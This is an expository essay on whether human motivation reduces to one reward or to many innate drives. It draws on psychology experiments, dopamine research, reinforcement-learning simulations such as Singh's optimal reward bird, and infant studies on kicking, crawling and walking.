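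People might also have a separate innate drive to follow norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed set of mental mechanisms for learning a community's rules, following them and punishing those who break them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a larger role, arguing that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history and that this helped norms to spread.

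A critic of Byrnes accepted that approval reward could explain why people follow norms, but doubted that it could explain how they came to punish those who break them. The critic argued that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse. Others learn that anger shows what a person values, and then people can win approval by getting angry when someone breaks a norm. This explanation would make a separate norm drive unnecessary, but nobody has tested it.

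### Short lists and long ones

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks people learn mainly from the general drives of curiosity and empowerment, while drives such as hunger and thirst switch off once they are satisfied. On his account, a baby first learns to control her arms. She then discovers that her parents' moods greatly affect what happens to her, so she learns to influence those too. Adults likewise want status because it gives them influence over other people. Cannell makes exceptions for sex and for altruism, so even his short list includes innate concern for others.

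*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) tested in simulation whether general rewards could make agents seek company. Two agents moved around a circular track and could feel only whether they were touching something, which could be the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that moved with the other agent but couldn't feel anything. Agents with a reward for curiosity showed no overall preference for each other, because they could also find surprises elsewhere. Agents with a reward for influencing and responding to each other spent most of their time together, and a reward for influence alone worked just as well.

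This supports Cannell's view that a desire for influence can make others attractive. But an agent counted as having influence only if it acted, then kept still and felt a related change. A fixed object can't respond like this, so a preference for company was partly built into the reward. In another task, one agent earned a reward only if the other went to the correct half of the track. The agents did better when both also had a reward for being influenced, which empowerment doesn't include.

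Byrnes thinks people have dozens of innate drives. He objects that babies can't calculate which actions will give them more options later, and that people often gain influence without seeking it. For example, someone with a quick temper may get her way because others are afraid to cross her, even if she has never thought about the advantages of being feared. He also argues that if people learned to want status only because it is useful, those who grew up in similar surroundings should want it about equally, but they don't. This last argument is fairly weak, because seeking status works better for some people than for others.

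The two theories often predict the same behaviour. Byrnes writes that his nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but cared little about being admired by a four-year-old who idolised him. Cannell could say that the parents have more influence over the boy's life, while Byrnes could say that important people cause more arousal. A better test would separate approval from influence. If a girl works to impress someone who can never affect her life, and keeps doing so after years of getting nothing from it, empowerment is a poor explanation. Only Byrnes's theory predicts that damage to a small group of cells in the hypothalamus could remove one social motive and leave the others intact.

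Byrnes and Cannell also disagree less than it seems. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, and Cannell thought this reasonable. They mostly disagree about how much of human behaviour the specific drives explain.

In 1943 Abraham Maslow proposed that people have needs for food and other bodily requirements, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation, which means developing their abilities as fully as they can. He thought a need usually becomes important only once the needs earlier in this list are largely satisfied. In 2011 Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed surveys of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. People tended to meet their basic needs first, but good relationships were linked to greater happiness even among those whose basic needs were not met. The strict version of Maslow's order is therefore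 probably wrong.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan list three psychological needs in their self-determination theory. Autonomy is the sense of acting by one's own choice, competence is the sense of being effective, and relatedness is the sense of being close to others. They predict that people do worse when these needs go unmet, even if they say they don't want autonomy or closeness. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Students who felt that their needs were met reported greater well-being, however much they said they wanted those things. But this was a correlation, and happier students may be more likely to feel that their needs are met.

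The theory also predicts that rewards that feel controlling can reduce people's interest in a task. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that expected payments generally reduced later interest, whereas praise tended to increase it. Empowerment doesn't predict this difference, since payment and praise can both follow reliably from what a person does.

Deci and Ryan identify needs mainly by the harm of going without them. But lacking something can harm people without giving them a drive to seek it, as with oxygen, so a list of needs is not necessarily a list of rewards.

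### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

If natural selection favours reproductive success, it may seem odd that it would build dozens of drives instead of a single reward for having descendants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with their optimal reward framework. They treat natural selection as a search for the reward function that leads a given learner to the greatest fitness:

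r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r, and F(h) is its fitness. E is the average over the environments the agent might live in and everything that might happen there. The "arg max" gives r*, the r that makes this average largest. The agent tries to maximise its reward and never observes F.

In one of their simulations, a bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from there. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

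The obvious reward is 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. A bird with this reward ate only about one worm in its whole life, on average, because it planned as if only what it could sense at that moment mattered. After eating at the end of the top corridor, it expected to find food there again and kept looking there. But the next worm was in another corridor, and no worm could return to the top one until the bird had eaten elsewhere. A bird that moved at random ate about 61 worms.

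Singh and colleagues then searched over rewards of the form

R = β_F φ_F + β_c(1 − 1/c)

φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The numbers β_F and β_c set how much eating and variety count. The best values were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety. Repeating an action after 2 steps then earns 0.989 × 0.5, or about 0.49, while repeating it after 20 steps earns about 0.94. The difference of 0.45 is about three times the reward for eating. So the bird keeps visiting corridors it hasn't been to recently and eats whatever it finds. It ate about 409 worms on average, although its reward was mostly for something that has no direct effect on fitness.

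The extra reward helps because the bird is a limited learner. If it could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly, a reward only for eating could work well. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who concluded that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values things like food and sex.

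A short life can have a similar effect. In another simulation, an agent lived in a space with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested made opening a box slightly more rewarding than doing nothing, even while the boxes were empty. The agent played with the boxes and so learned where they were and how to open them before the food appeared.

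Social drives might have evolved for similar reasons. A toddler can't work out that a reputation for kindness will bring her allies in twenty years, and she can't try out many childhoods to see which works best. If approval is rewarding now, she can build a good reputation without understanding what it is for. But the framework could equally justify a general drive for empowerment, if that drive led our ancestors to have more surviving children. In the simulations, Singh and colleagues chose the candidate rewards, the learner and the environments. Nobody knows enough about their equivalents in human evolution to calculate which drives people should have.

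## Whether the drives add up to one quantity

A hungry girl finds blackberries behind some thorns. She wants the berries, dislikes being scratched, and is curious about a rustling further along the hedge. If she maximises a single reward, all three must count on the same scale, so that enough berries make up for a scratch and a strange enough noise draws her away from the berries. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

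R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are her rewards from food, pain and curiosity, and the weights w set how much each counts toward the total. If a berry adds 1 to the total and a scratch subtracts 3, she will accept a scratch to get four berries but not to get two.

She might instead give pain strict priority, always picking the least painful spot and counting berries only to choose between spots that hurt equally. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that no single number can represent such an ordering. This is true if scratches can be arbitrarily faint, because nine berries will then outweigh some of them however heavily she weights pain. If she only ever gets whole scratches and never more than nine berries, subtracting 10 from the berry count for each scratch preserves the ordering.

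A drive that stops mattering once it is satisfied is easier to fit on the scale. If each berry adds 1 up to the twentieth and nothing after that, and a broken arm subtracts 500, no number of berries can make up for a broken arm. The continuity condition still requires berries to make up for a small enough risk of one, and twenty berries would be worth any risk below 4%.

### Accepting a shock for food or an answer

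Lau, Ozono and colleagues measured trade-offs like these in adults who had not eaten for a while (*Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, 2020). Each participant watched a magic trick or saw a picture of food, and rated how much they wanted the secret or the food. A wheel then showed their risk of losing a lottery, which ranged from 17% to 83%. Participants who accepted the gamble might get the secret or the food after the experiment if they won, but could expect an electric shock if they lost.

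In the first experiment, 32 people were more likely to accept a gamble when they wanted the prize more, and less likely when the risk was higher. On the scales in the researchers' statistical model, one step up in the desire rating multiplied the odds of accepting by about 2.1, and one step up in the risk multiplied them by about 0.46, so the two steps roughly cancelled out. The researchers found no reliable difference between food and magic tricks. In a second experiment, 29 people also estimated their chances of winning. Their estimates hardly changed with how curious or hungry they were, so they seem to have accepted the risk knowingly.

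This is good evidence that curiosity, hunger and pain trade off against one another, at least when the pain is brief and harmless, but it doesn't show that their relative weights are fixed. *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* reports that flies starved for 24 hours were more willing than fed flies to cross an electrified zone to reach food. A weight for food that rises with hunger can explain this, but a fixed weight can't. The homeostatic formula already includes a weight that rises with hunger.

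### Shock pens and quiet rooms

Curiosity can lead people to accept pain even when satisfying it brings no other benefit. Hsee and Ruan report four experiments on this in *The Pandora Effect* (2016). Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* describes the first, in which participants in a waiting room could play with some pens. For one group, a green dot marked ordinary pens and a red dot marked pens that gave a shock. For the other, every pen had a yellow dot and might or might not give a shock. Each group had 27 students, according to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, and those who didn't know which pens gave shocks clicked more of the pens and got more shocks.

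Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who acted to resolve the uncertainty felt worse than those who had known the outcomes. People who first predicted their feelings, at the researchers' request, clicked fewer pens and felt happier, according to Medical Xpress (2016). A reward theorist can say that those who made no prediction maximised expected reward but were wrong about how rewarding the outcome would be. Alternatively, satisfying curiosity may be rewarding without being pleasant, as Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking allows. In either case, predicting their feelings changed how much weight people gave to curiosity relative to pain.

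In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked 55 students to sit alone in a room for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. The room had a button that gave an electric shock, which the students had already tried. Most had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again, yet 25 students pressed the button. Wilson's team concluded that people find entertaining themselves by thinking so unpleasant that they will take a shock to escape it. *Is thinking really aversive?* objects that only 17% gave themselves more than two shocks, so nearly everyone spent nearly all the time thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by the data.

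*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments that tested the escape explanation. In one, participants had buttons for mild, medium and strong shocks and a fourth button that did nothing. 88% gave themselves shocks, although the harmless button should have been enough for anyone who only wanted a distraction. In another, helping some people to think pleasant thoughts made no significant difference to how many shocked themselves. Participants pressed most in the first few minutes. Fewer took shocks if they had sampled every strength beforehand (80%, compared with 89%), as one would expect if they were curious about how the shocks felt.

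Something outweighed the pain, and Eder and colleagues make a reasonable case that it was curiosity, although excitement and boredom may also have contributed. This uncertainty matters for the theory of a single reward, because nobody can work out how much pain a motive outweighs without knowing what the motive is.

### Stroking before a heel prick

When two drives act at once, one may change the other's signal instead of adding to it. Gursul, Goksan and colleagues (2018), in *Stroking modulates noxious-evoked brain activity in human infants*, brushed 30 newborns' skin before mild pokes. Brushing at 3 cm/s, a speed that activates C-tactile afferents well, reduced the pain-related brain response to the first poke by about 60%, while brushing at 30 cm/s had no significant effect. In another 32 babies, slow brushing before a heel prick for a blood test reduced the response by about 40%. The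 babies' withdrawal reflexes did not change significantly.

If stroking only added a pleasant reward of +1 to a pain signal of −5, the total would be −4. If it also cut the pain signal by 40%, to −3, the total would be −2. A single reward can include this interaction, but it would not be a simple sum of the two original signals.

The effect is uncertain. *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials* reports a similar reduction in a follow-up by the same group with 40 newborns, but they did not assign the babies to groups at random. Hauck, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of parental touch on relieving acute procedural pain in neonates*, ran a randomised trial with 112 newborns, whose parents stroked them either before or after the heel prick. They had planned to detect a 40% reduction, or about 0.43 on their scale. The measured reduction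 was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.42 to an increase of 0.20. Stroking by a parent's hand therefore probably does not have the large effect that the brush seemed to have.

### When payment reduces interest

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied preschool children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew to win a certificate with a gold seal, some got the certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free play drawing, compared with 17 to 18% in the other two groups. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

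This finding is a problem for the idea that rewards simply add up. If drawing is worth 2 to a girl and the certificate is worth 3, drawing for the certificate is worth 5. Once there are no more certificates, drawing should be worth 2 again, so she should draw as much as a girl who never heard of them. Ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't explain the finding either, because her estimate of the value of drawing would rise towards 5 and then fall back towards 2, so for a while she should draw more than the other girl.

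Psychologists have argued for decades about how much rewards undermine people's interest in a task. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found no general harm from rewards, except when people expected a tangible reward just for doing the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis included dull tasks, which people had little interest in to begin with. In their own review, expected payments reduced how much people chose to do an interesting task by about 0.36 standard deviations. At that size, about 64% of unpaid people would do more of the task than the average paid person.

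The effect may also be brief. In 2017 Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky paid people for a task, stopped paying, and kept recording whether they chose to do it. Participants did less of it right after the payments stopped, but soon returned to their original level or above. The researchers concluded that people wanted a break after working hard for the money, not that they had lost interest. Wanting a break doesn't easily explain why the children were still drawing less a week or more later.

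A reward theorist has several possible replies. The children may have inferred from the promise of a certificate that drawing is something adults have to reward, and so expected to enjoy it less. This fits the result for the surprise certificate, which came too late to make them think they were drawing for a prize. If acting by one's own choice is itself rewarding, as in Deci and Ryan's theory, the promised certificate may have taken away some of that reward. Or the children may have been disappointed. A girl who expects a reward of 5 and gets 2 has a prediction error of −3, and if such errors directly discourage her from drawing, she will draw less until her expectations adjust.

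These replies make different predictions. Disappointment should fade after a few unpaid sessions, but a belief that drawing is a chore could last. If loss of autonomy explains the effect, a payment that feels like praise should do less harm. The undermining effect is therefore strong evidence against the idea that children add a fixed reward for drawing to a fixed reward for the certificate, but it is compatible with a single reward that depends on what the child believes.

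### A common scale in the brain

If the brain compares different kinds of things on one scale, some of its activity should follow their value regardless of what they are. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, followed how much people valued snacks, trinkets and money. In an experiment reported by Neuroscience News, people accepted or rejected offers that combined money with pain. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose with the money and fell with the pain. Mathieu Roy, the senior researcher, called this "almost a common currency".

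Lau and colleagues found something similar for food and curiosity when they repeated their experiment with 61 people in a brain scanner. The nucleus accumbens responded more to magic tricks, trivia questions and foods that people went on to gamble for, and the caudate, another part of the striatum, responded more when they accepted the gamble. The scans showed few differences between food and curiosity. But *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* reports that when people chose to find out about opportunities they had missed, the caudate was more active and the nucleus accumbens was not.

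Brain scans are weak evidence for a common scale because each point in the image averages over a huge number of cells. Cells that respond to food and cells that respond to curiosity could sit side by side and look like one signal. Vamplew and colleagues accept that there may be something like a common currency, but point out that its exchange rates change with context. For instance, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds more strongly to food when a person is hungry.

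In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from individual dopamine neurons in mice running through a virtual maze, and found that different neurons responded to the mouse's position, its speed or the cues it passed. In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons send the same prediction error. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take findings like Engelhard's as a challenge to the idea of a single reward, and cite a 2024 model by Rachel Lee and colleagues.

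That model can work with a single reward, however, because it divides only the prediction into parts. If a mouse expects 0.5 of a reward because of a cue and 0.3 because it is near the end of the maze, one neuron can carry the error in the first part and another the error in the second, and the errors can still add up to the ordinary prediction error for one reward. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons also differ in how optimistic their predictions are, so that a middling reward produces a negative error in some and a positive error in others. These neurons could still all be predicting the same quantity.

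The tail of the striatum gives better evidence for separate signals. In 2018 William Menegas and colleagues found that dopamine there responded to threatening things and taught mice to avoid them, which a general reward signal would not do. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues report in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) that hunger reduces dopamine signalling in this region and so changes how mice explore a new object. One drive can therefore affect another through one part of the dopamine system.

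Signals about different bodily needs also reach dopamine neurons by different routes. In 2022 James Grove and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in thirsty mice responded as water entered the blood, tens of minutes after a drink, while others responded to nutrients in the gut. Hamidi and Deacon cite more recent work on separate bodily pathways that act before the signal reaches dopamine neurons. Signals from separate pathways can still be combined into one total. Dopamine's different effects in different parts of the striatum are harder to reconcile with a single signal.

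### One reward or several

In the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities of natural and artificial intelligence. They noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues replied that some sensible compromises between those goals are never the best choice under any weights.

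Suppose a walker who has run out of food and water can camp in one of three places. The orchard offers 10 units of food and no water, the stream offers 10 units of water and no food, and the wood offers 4 units of each. She scores each place by a weighted sum of its food and water, with weights that add up to 1. The wood always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. So whatever the weights, she never chooses the wood, even though it is the only place with both food and water.

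She can choose the wood on the basis of a single number if that number isn't a weighted sum. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function, for example, can add up the squared distances of the two levels from their set points. If both levels start at zero and both set points are 10, the orchard and the stream each leave a drive of 0² + 10² = 100, while the wood leaves 6² + 6² = 72, so the wood is best because it leaves the lowest drive. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives does not rule out a single reward, because a fixed drive function combines them into one number, and the situation can include whatever makes their weights change.

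Their own objection is that drives often work as limits to stay within, because the body has lethal limits. A fisherman, for example, can stay in the harbour and catch 2 fish safely, or go beyond the reef and catch 10 with a 2% risk of capsizing. He wants as many fish as possible while keeping his average risk to at most 1% per trip. His best plan is to go beyond the reef half the time, which brings 6 fish per trip on average. No single reward makes this plan better than always fishing in one place. If the reward subtracts 4 fish for each percentage point of risk, the harbour and the reef are both worth 2, and so is any mixture of them. If it subtracts any other amount, he should always go to the same place.

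His preferences also violate the independence axiom. He prefers the harbour to the reef, because the reef breaks his limit. Yet he would rather toss a coin between the two than choose the harbour, because the coin toss stays within the limit and brings more fish.

The argument is valid, but it applies only if people or animals have limits of exactly this kind. The fisherman would have to be indifferent between zero risk and a 1% risk, yet refuse a 1.01% risk for any number of fish. A penalty that rises steeply near a lethal limit is more plausible, and a drive function can produce one. If the penalty is the tenth power of the distance from the set point, it is 1 at a distance of 1 unit and 59,049 at 3 units. Seeing the fisherman go out half the time wouldn't be enough to support Hamidi and Deacon. He may go beyond the reef when his larder is empty and stay in the harbour when it is full,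 which a single reward that depends on the larder can explain. His choices would have to look random even to someone who knew what was in the larder.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution produces ways of living that nobody can rank, such as those of grass and grasshoppers. This is weak evidence about whether one person can rank her own options.

The remaining objection is mainly about learning. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that observes only a total has no basis for changing its behaviour when its goals change. A child who has learned only that the kitchen is worth 5 doesn't know whether to go there when she is thirsty, but she would know if she had learned separately that it is good for food and poor for water. The salt-starved rats in Berridge's experiment rushed to a lever that had only ever brought them an unpleasant taste, so they must have stored more about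 the lever than a total of past rewards. Their brains could still have combined this knowledge into one number when the lever appeared.

*Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* describes a model that combines two drives in this way. The agent adds the reward it expects to c times the information it expects, where c is a weight. If c is strongly negative, the agent avoids new information and repeats its first choice. As with the reward for a caress, the total is informative only if the weight can be determined from something other than the agent's choices, and nobody has a measure of curiosity or autonomy that would make this possible.

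A theorist can still test for a common scale without knowing the weights. If a woman will accept at most a 40% risk of a shock for a sandwich, and the same risk for a magician's secret, she should be indifferent between the sandwich and the secret if she uses a single scale. If she reliably took the sandwich when she was just as hungry and just as curious as before, she would not be using one scale for food, answers and shocks. Lau and colleagues had people risk the same shocks for food and for answers, but never had them choose between food and answers.

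## What infants do with and without reward

The adults who risked a shock for a snack or a magician's secret had spent decades learning the value of food and secrets. Infants have had much less time to acquire rewards, so their innate rewards are easier to identify. Studies of infants don't settle which rewards are innate, though, because infants start learning in the womb and some innate drives mature late.

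### Newborns and their mothers' voices

In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten newborns under three days old a dry teat to suck and headphones. Babies suck in bursts with pauses between them, and the researchers first measured each baby's usual pause. For half the babies, longer pauses then turned on a recording of their mother reading a story, and shorter pauses turned on another woman reading it. The pairing was reversed for the other half.

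Eight of the ten babies changed their pauses in the direction that brought their mother's voice. If babies changed at random, at least eight would go the right way about 5% of the time, so this count alone isn't strong evidence. But when the researchers reversed the rule for some of the babies, those babies adjusted their pauses to match. A voice that merely excited or calmed the babies would not have made some pause for longer and others for less time. In a second experiment, with 16 babies, a signal indicated whose voice they would hear if they sucked. By the last third of the session, the babies were about 24% more likely to suck when the signal indicated their mother's voice.

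The experiments are therefore good evidence that newborns learn from reward. But the newborns had probably learned to find their mother's voice rewarding before birth, because it reaches the fetus. DeCasper and Phyllis Prescott found in 1984 that newborns did not prefer their father's voice to another man's, although they had heard their father since birth. In 1986 DeCasper and Melanie Spence asked pregnant women to read one story aloud every day for about the last six weeks of pregnancy. Their newborns sucked in the way that played this story rather than a new one, even when another woman was reading. Perhaps babies innately like familiar sounds and learn in the womb which sounds are familiar.

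### Kicking to move a mobile

In 1969 Carolyn Rovee, later Rovee-Collier, and David Rovee hung mobiles over the cots of infants aged 9 to 12 weeks. For some infants, they tied a ribbon from the ankle to the mobile, so that harder kicks moved it more. Infants in such experiments typically double or triple their kicking rate within minutes. In the 1969 experiment, other infants watched an adult move the mobile and did not kick more, so the extra kicking wasn't simply excitement at seeing it move. Rovee-Collier later found that three-month-olds still kicked more when they saw the mobile again about a week later.

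Infants can also discover the connection without a demonstration. In *Infant Exploratory Learning*, those who discovered it changed how they kicked, moving their hips and knees less in step with each other than young infants normally do. Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) note in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* that the method has seemed less reliable in laboratories than in infants' homes.

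The reward could be the sight of the mobile moving or the infant's control over it. An infant who can make the mobile move or stay still has up to 1 bit of empowerment, but she has none if an adult moves it at random, even though the movement looks the same.

John Watson found some evidence in 1972 that infants enjoy control. He gave eight-week-olds a mobile that turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow. Over two weeks the infants pressed more often, and their mothers reported that they smiled and cooed at the mobile. Infants whose mobile turned regardless of what they did showed much less of this. In 1990, Michael Lewis and colleagues taught infants aged two to eight months to pull a string to see a picture and hear music. When the string stopped working, the infants looked angry and pulled harder.

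However, the four-month-olds who sucked harder to brighten a picture did not suck harder when sucking made it fade, although they had just as much control over it. If infants find control rewarding, the reward would have to depend on the effect they produce.

### Coordination instead of reward

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, argue that reward is the wrong explanation for the kicking. They tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months through four phases. The mobile was still in the first phase, and an experimenter moved it in the second. In the third, a ribbon connected one foot to a sensor that controlled the mobile's motor. In the fourth, the experimenter detached the ribbon and the mobile stayed still.

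The infants moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter started the mobile. In their first minute with the ribbon, they still moved their feet only about 6.4 metres, but in their most active minute they moved them 10.1 metres. After the experimenter detached the ribbon, they moved them 10.3 metres per minute. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the moving mobile doesn't simply reward kicking, because it first made the infants freeze and they kept kicking when it no longer moved.

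Reward could still explain both results. If the mobile moves whatever the infant does, she has no reason to kick, and she may keep still to watch. She may also keep kicking after the ribbon is gone because it takes time to learn that kicking no longer works. If kicking starts with a value of 1 and her learning rate is 0.02, 30 kicks that fail to move the mobile reduce the value only to about 0.55. The same learner could have acquired the habit during the experiment, since 100 successful kicks would raise the value from zero to 0.87.

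With the ribbon attached, infants typically moved for about three seconds and then paused for about two. Sloan and colleagues point out that an infant who never paused couldn't tell whether something else was moving the mobile. Some infants suddenly became much more active. One boy's rate of movement nearly doubled about 95 seconds after the experimenter attached the ribbon, which the researchers interpret as the moment he discovered that he controlled the mobile.

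Sloan and colleagues describe this change as a phase transition, an abrupt switch in how the infant and the mobile move together, like going from walking to running as a treadmill speeds up. Fujihira and Taga (2023), in *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*, also model the mobile task without a reward signal. But a sudden change doesn't show that reward is absent, because an action's value can grow gradually and behaviour can switch once that value exceeds another action's. Sloan and colleagues also suggest that infants have an intrinsic drive to explore, which could work through reward. Their results are stronger evidence that infants test what they control than that they do so without reward.

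### Movement without an obvious outcome

Some early movement almost certainly doesn't depend on reward. Fujihira and Taga report that spontaneous movements begin about 7.5 weeks into gestation. The cortex has barely begun to form by then, so the fetus can't be moving because it expects a reward. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*, which used wearable sensors, found that after birth, infants make thousands of leg movements a day.

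Babies also twitch in their sleep. Mark Blumberg, who studies these twitches, thinks they help the brain learn how the body is connected. A twitch of the wrist produces a sensation from the wrist, and the brain can learn without a reward that the two go together. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) warn against treating early movements as signs of what infants know or want, since this assumes that the cortex already controls those movements.

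Spontaneous movement still helps an agent that learns from reward. An infant who never kicked could not discover that kicking moves the mobile. Movement can start without reward, and reward can then make some movements more common.

Older infants also move a lot for no obvious reason. According to *Increasing the cost of movement*, about 60% of their bouts of crawling or walking do not end near a toy, a caregiver or something to climb. Many bouts of walking last only one to three steps. In *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018) found that 15-month-olds moved just as much in an empty room as in a room full of toys, such as balls and a stroller.

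Infants do sometimes set out for a place. Head-mounted cameras show that when they reach a destination, they have usually looked at it first and taken a short, straight path to it. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* found that infants act towards particular targets more often as they learn to move around. But reaching things can't be the only reason they walk, or they would have walked less in the empty room.

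An infant walking around an empty room could still find the changing view or the walking itself rewarding. She could also be walking without any reward, much as she kicked when she was younger. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether she learns an arbitrary action, such as pressing a panel, when it opens a gate and lets her walk about.

### Falling while learning to walk

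Skilled crawlers take up walking even though it seems at first to be a bad choice. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers aged 12 months can judge whether a drop is safe to within a centimetre. New walkers of the same age step over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half of all trials, and an experimenter has to catch them. Most infants both crawl and walk for several weeks, so they can compare the two, yet they keep walking.

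Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed infants playing freely and counted their steps and falls. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda give the figures for 12-month-olds:

| Per hour of free play | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 17 | 32 |
| Steps | 636 | 1,456 |
| Distance | 100 m | 297 m |
| Share of time moving | 20% | 33% |

The walkers fell nearly twice as often as the crawlers, but they also moved much more. The crawlers fell 17 times per 100 metres and the walkers about 11 times. Per hour spent moving, the crawlers fell about 85 times and the walkers 97. Adolph and colleagues found no difference in fall rates once they accounted for activity.

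Suppose a metre of travel has a reward of 1 and a fall has a reward of −f. An hour's play then gives a total reward of 297 − 32f to the walker and 100 − 17f to the crawler. Walking is better unless a fall is as bad as losing more than about 13 metres of travel. This shows that persisting with walking can be sensible, but it doesn't show that infants find distance rewarding, because the observer chose that reward after seeing what the infants did.

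Falls seem to harm or discourage infants very little. Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Walking and falling* that an infant's fall would involve about 18 times as much energy if she were as big and fast as an adult. She also bends her knees, puts out her hands and usually lands on a padded part of her body. Infants rarely cry after a fall and are typically playing again within two seconds. They then move as much as before and don't avoid the place where they fell.

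Infants can learn from falls. Joh and Adolph (2006), in *Learning from falling*, had children aged 15 to 39 months walk towards a clearly marked pit of soft foam. At every age, many needed several falls before they learned to avoid it. In later experiments, some younger infants kept falling into such a pit but changed how they approached and touched it. They had apparently learned what would happen and didn't mind, so measuring only avoidance would have missed what they learned.

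Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated robot to test whether ignoring falls helps a learner. In each of 12,500 simulations, the robot practised on paths that real infants had walked. It earned reward for distance covered towards each destination and lost between 0 and 500 points for a fall. It walked farthest when falls carried no penalty, and the advantage was larger on paths it had not practised. Training without a penalty also led to the most improvement on a test score that subtracted the standard penalty of 5 points for each fall. The best reward for learning therefore differed from the measure of success, as it did for the bird that Singh and colleagues rewarded mainly for variety.

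Falling still had a consequence for the robot, which covered less ground while it was down. The robot could also walk slowly before training began, so the experiment provides little evidence about first steps. Its designers gave it destinations and rewarded it for approaching them, whereas infants often walk without a destination or a reward for approaching one. The simulation supports the idea that heavy punishment for falling would slow learning, but not any particular account of why infants want to walk.

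### Why infants switch to walking

Adolph and colleagues suggest that infants switch from crawling to walking because walking takes them farther and faster without more falls for the distance they cover. If the risk of falling affects this choice, infants should crawl again when walking becomes riskier. Experienced walkers do this on steep slopes or when researchers put slippery soles on their shoes. New walkers often don't. They walk over the edge of a 50° slope on 75% of trials, and when researchers place them there on their hands and knees, about half stand up and fall. The comparison of falls may depend on where infants play, since *Locomotor Experience Before Walking* found that ten infants at home rarely fell while crawling. Even if walking doesn't lead to more falls over the same distance, that explains why falls don't put infants off walking, but not what attracts them to it.

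Walking may attract infants because it lets them see and reach more. A crawler mostly sees the floor in front of her hands, while a walker sees the whole room. At 13 months, walkers went to distant objects 12 times an hour and crawlers 4 times. Walkers carried objects 43 times an hour and crawlers 6 times. If this is why infants walk, those who gain less from standing up should be slower to take it up. Blind infants do usually walk several months later than others, but that could be because vision also helps with balance. The differences between walkers and crawlers may also have another cause, because infants who were already more active may have walked earlier. Infants also can't learn that walking has these benefits until they have tried it, and Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda say that nobody knows what prompts the first steps.

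Curiosity could explain why infants start walking before it is useful. If progress in a skill is rewarding, an infant who crawls well should turn to walking, because she has little left to learn about crawling, and she should practise most while she is improving fastest. Baldassarre and colleagues describe simulations in which improvement was the best signal for deciding which skill to practise. Infants who can walk soon try to run, spin and climb, as this explanation predicts. It doesn't explain why they keep walking once they are good at it, though by then walking has become useful. A better test would be to measure how fast each infant improves and see whether she practises less when she stops improving.

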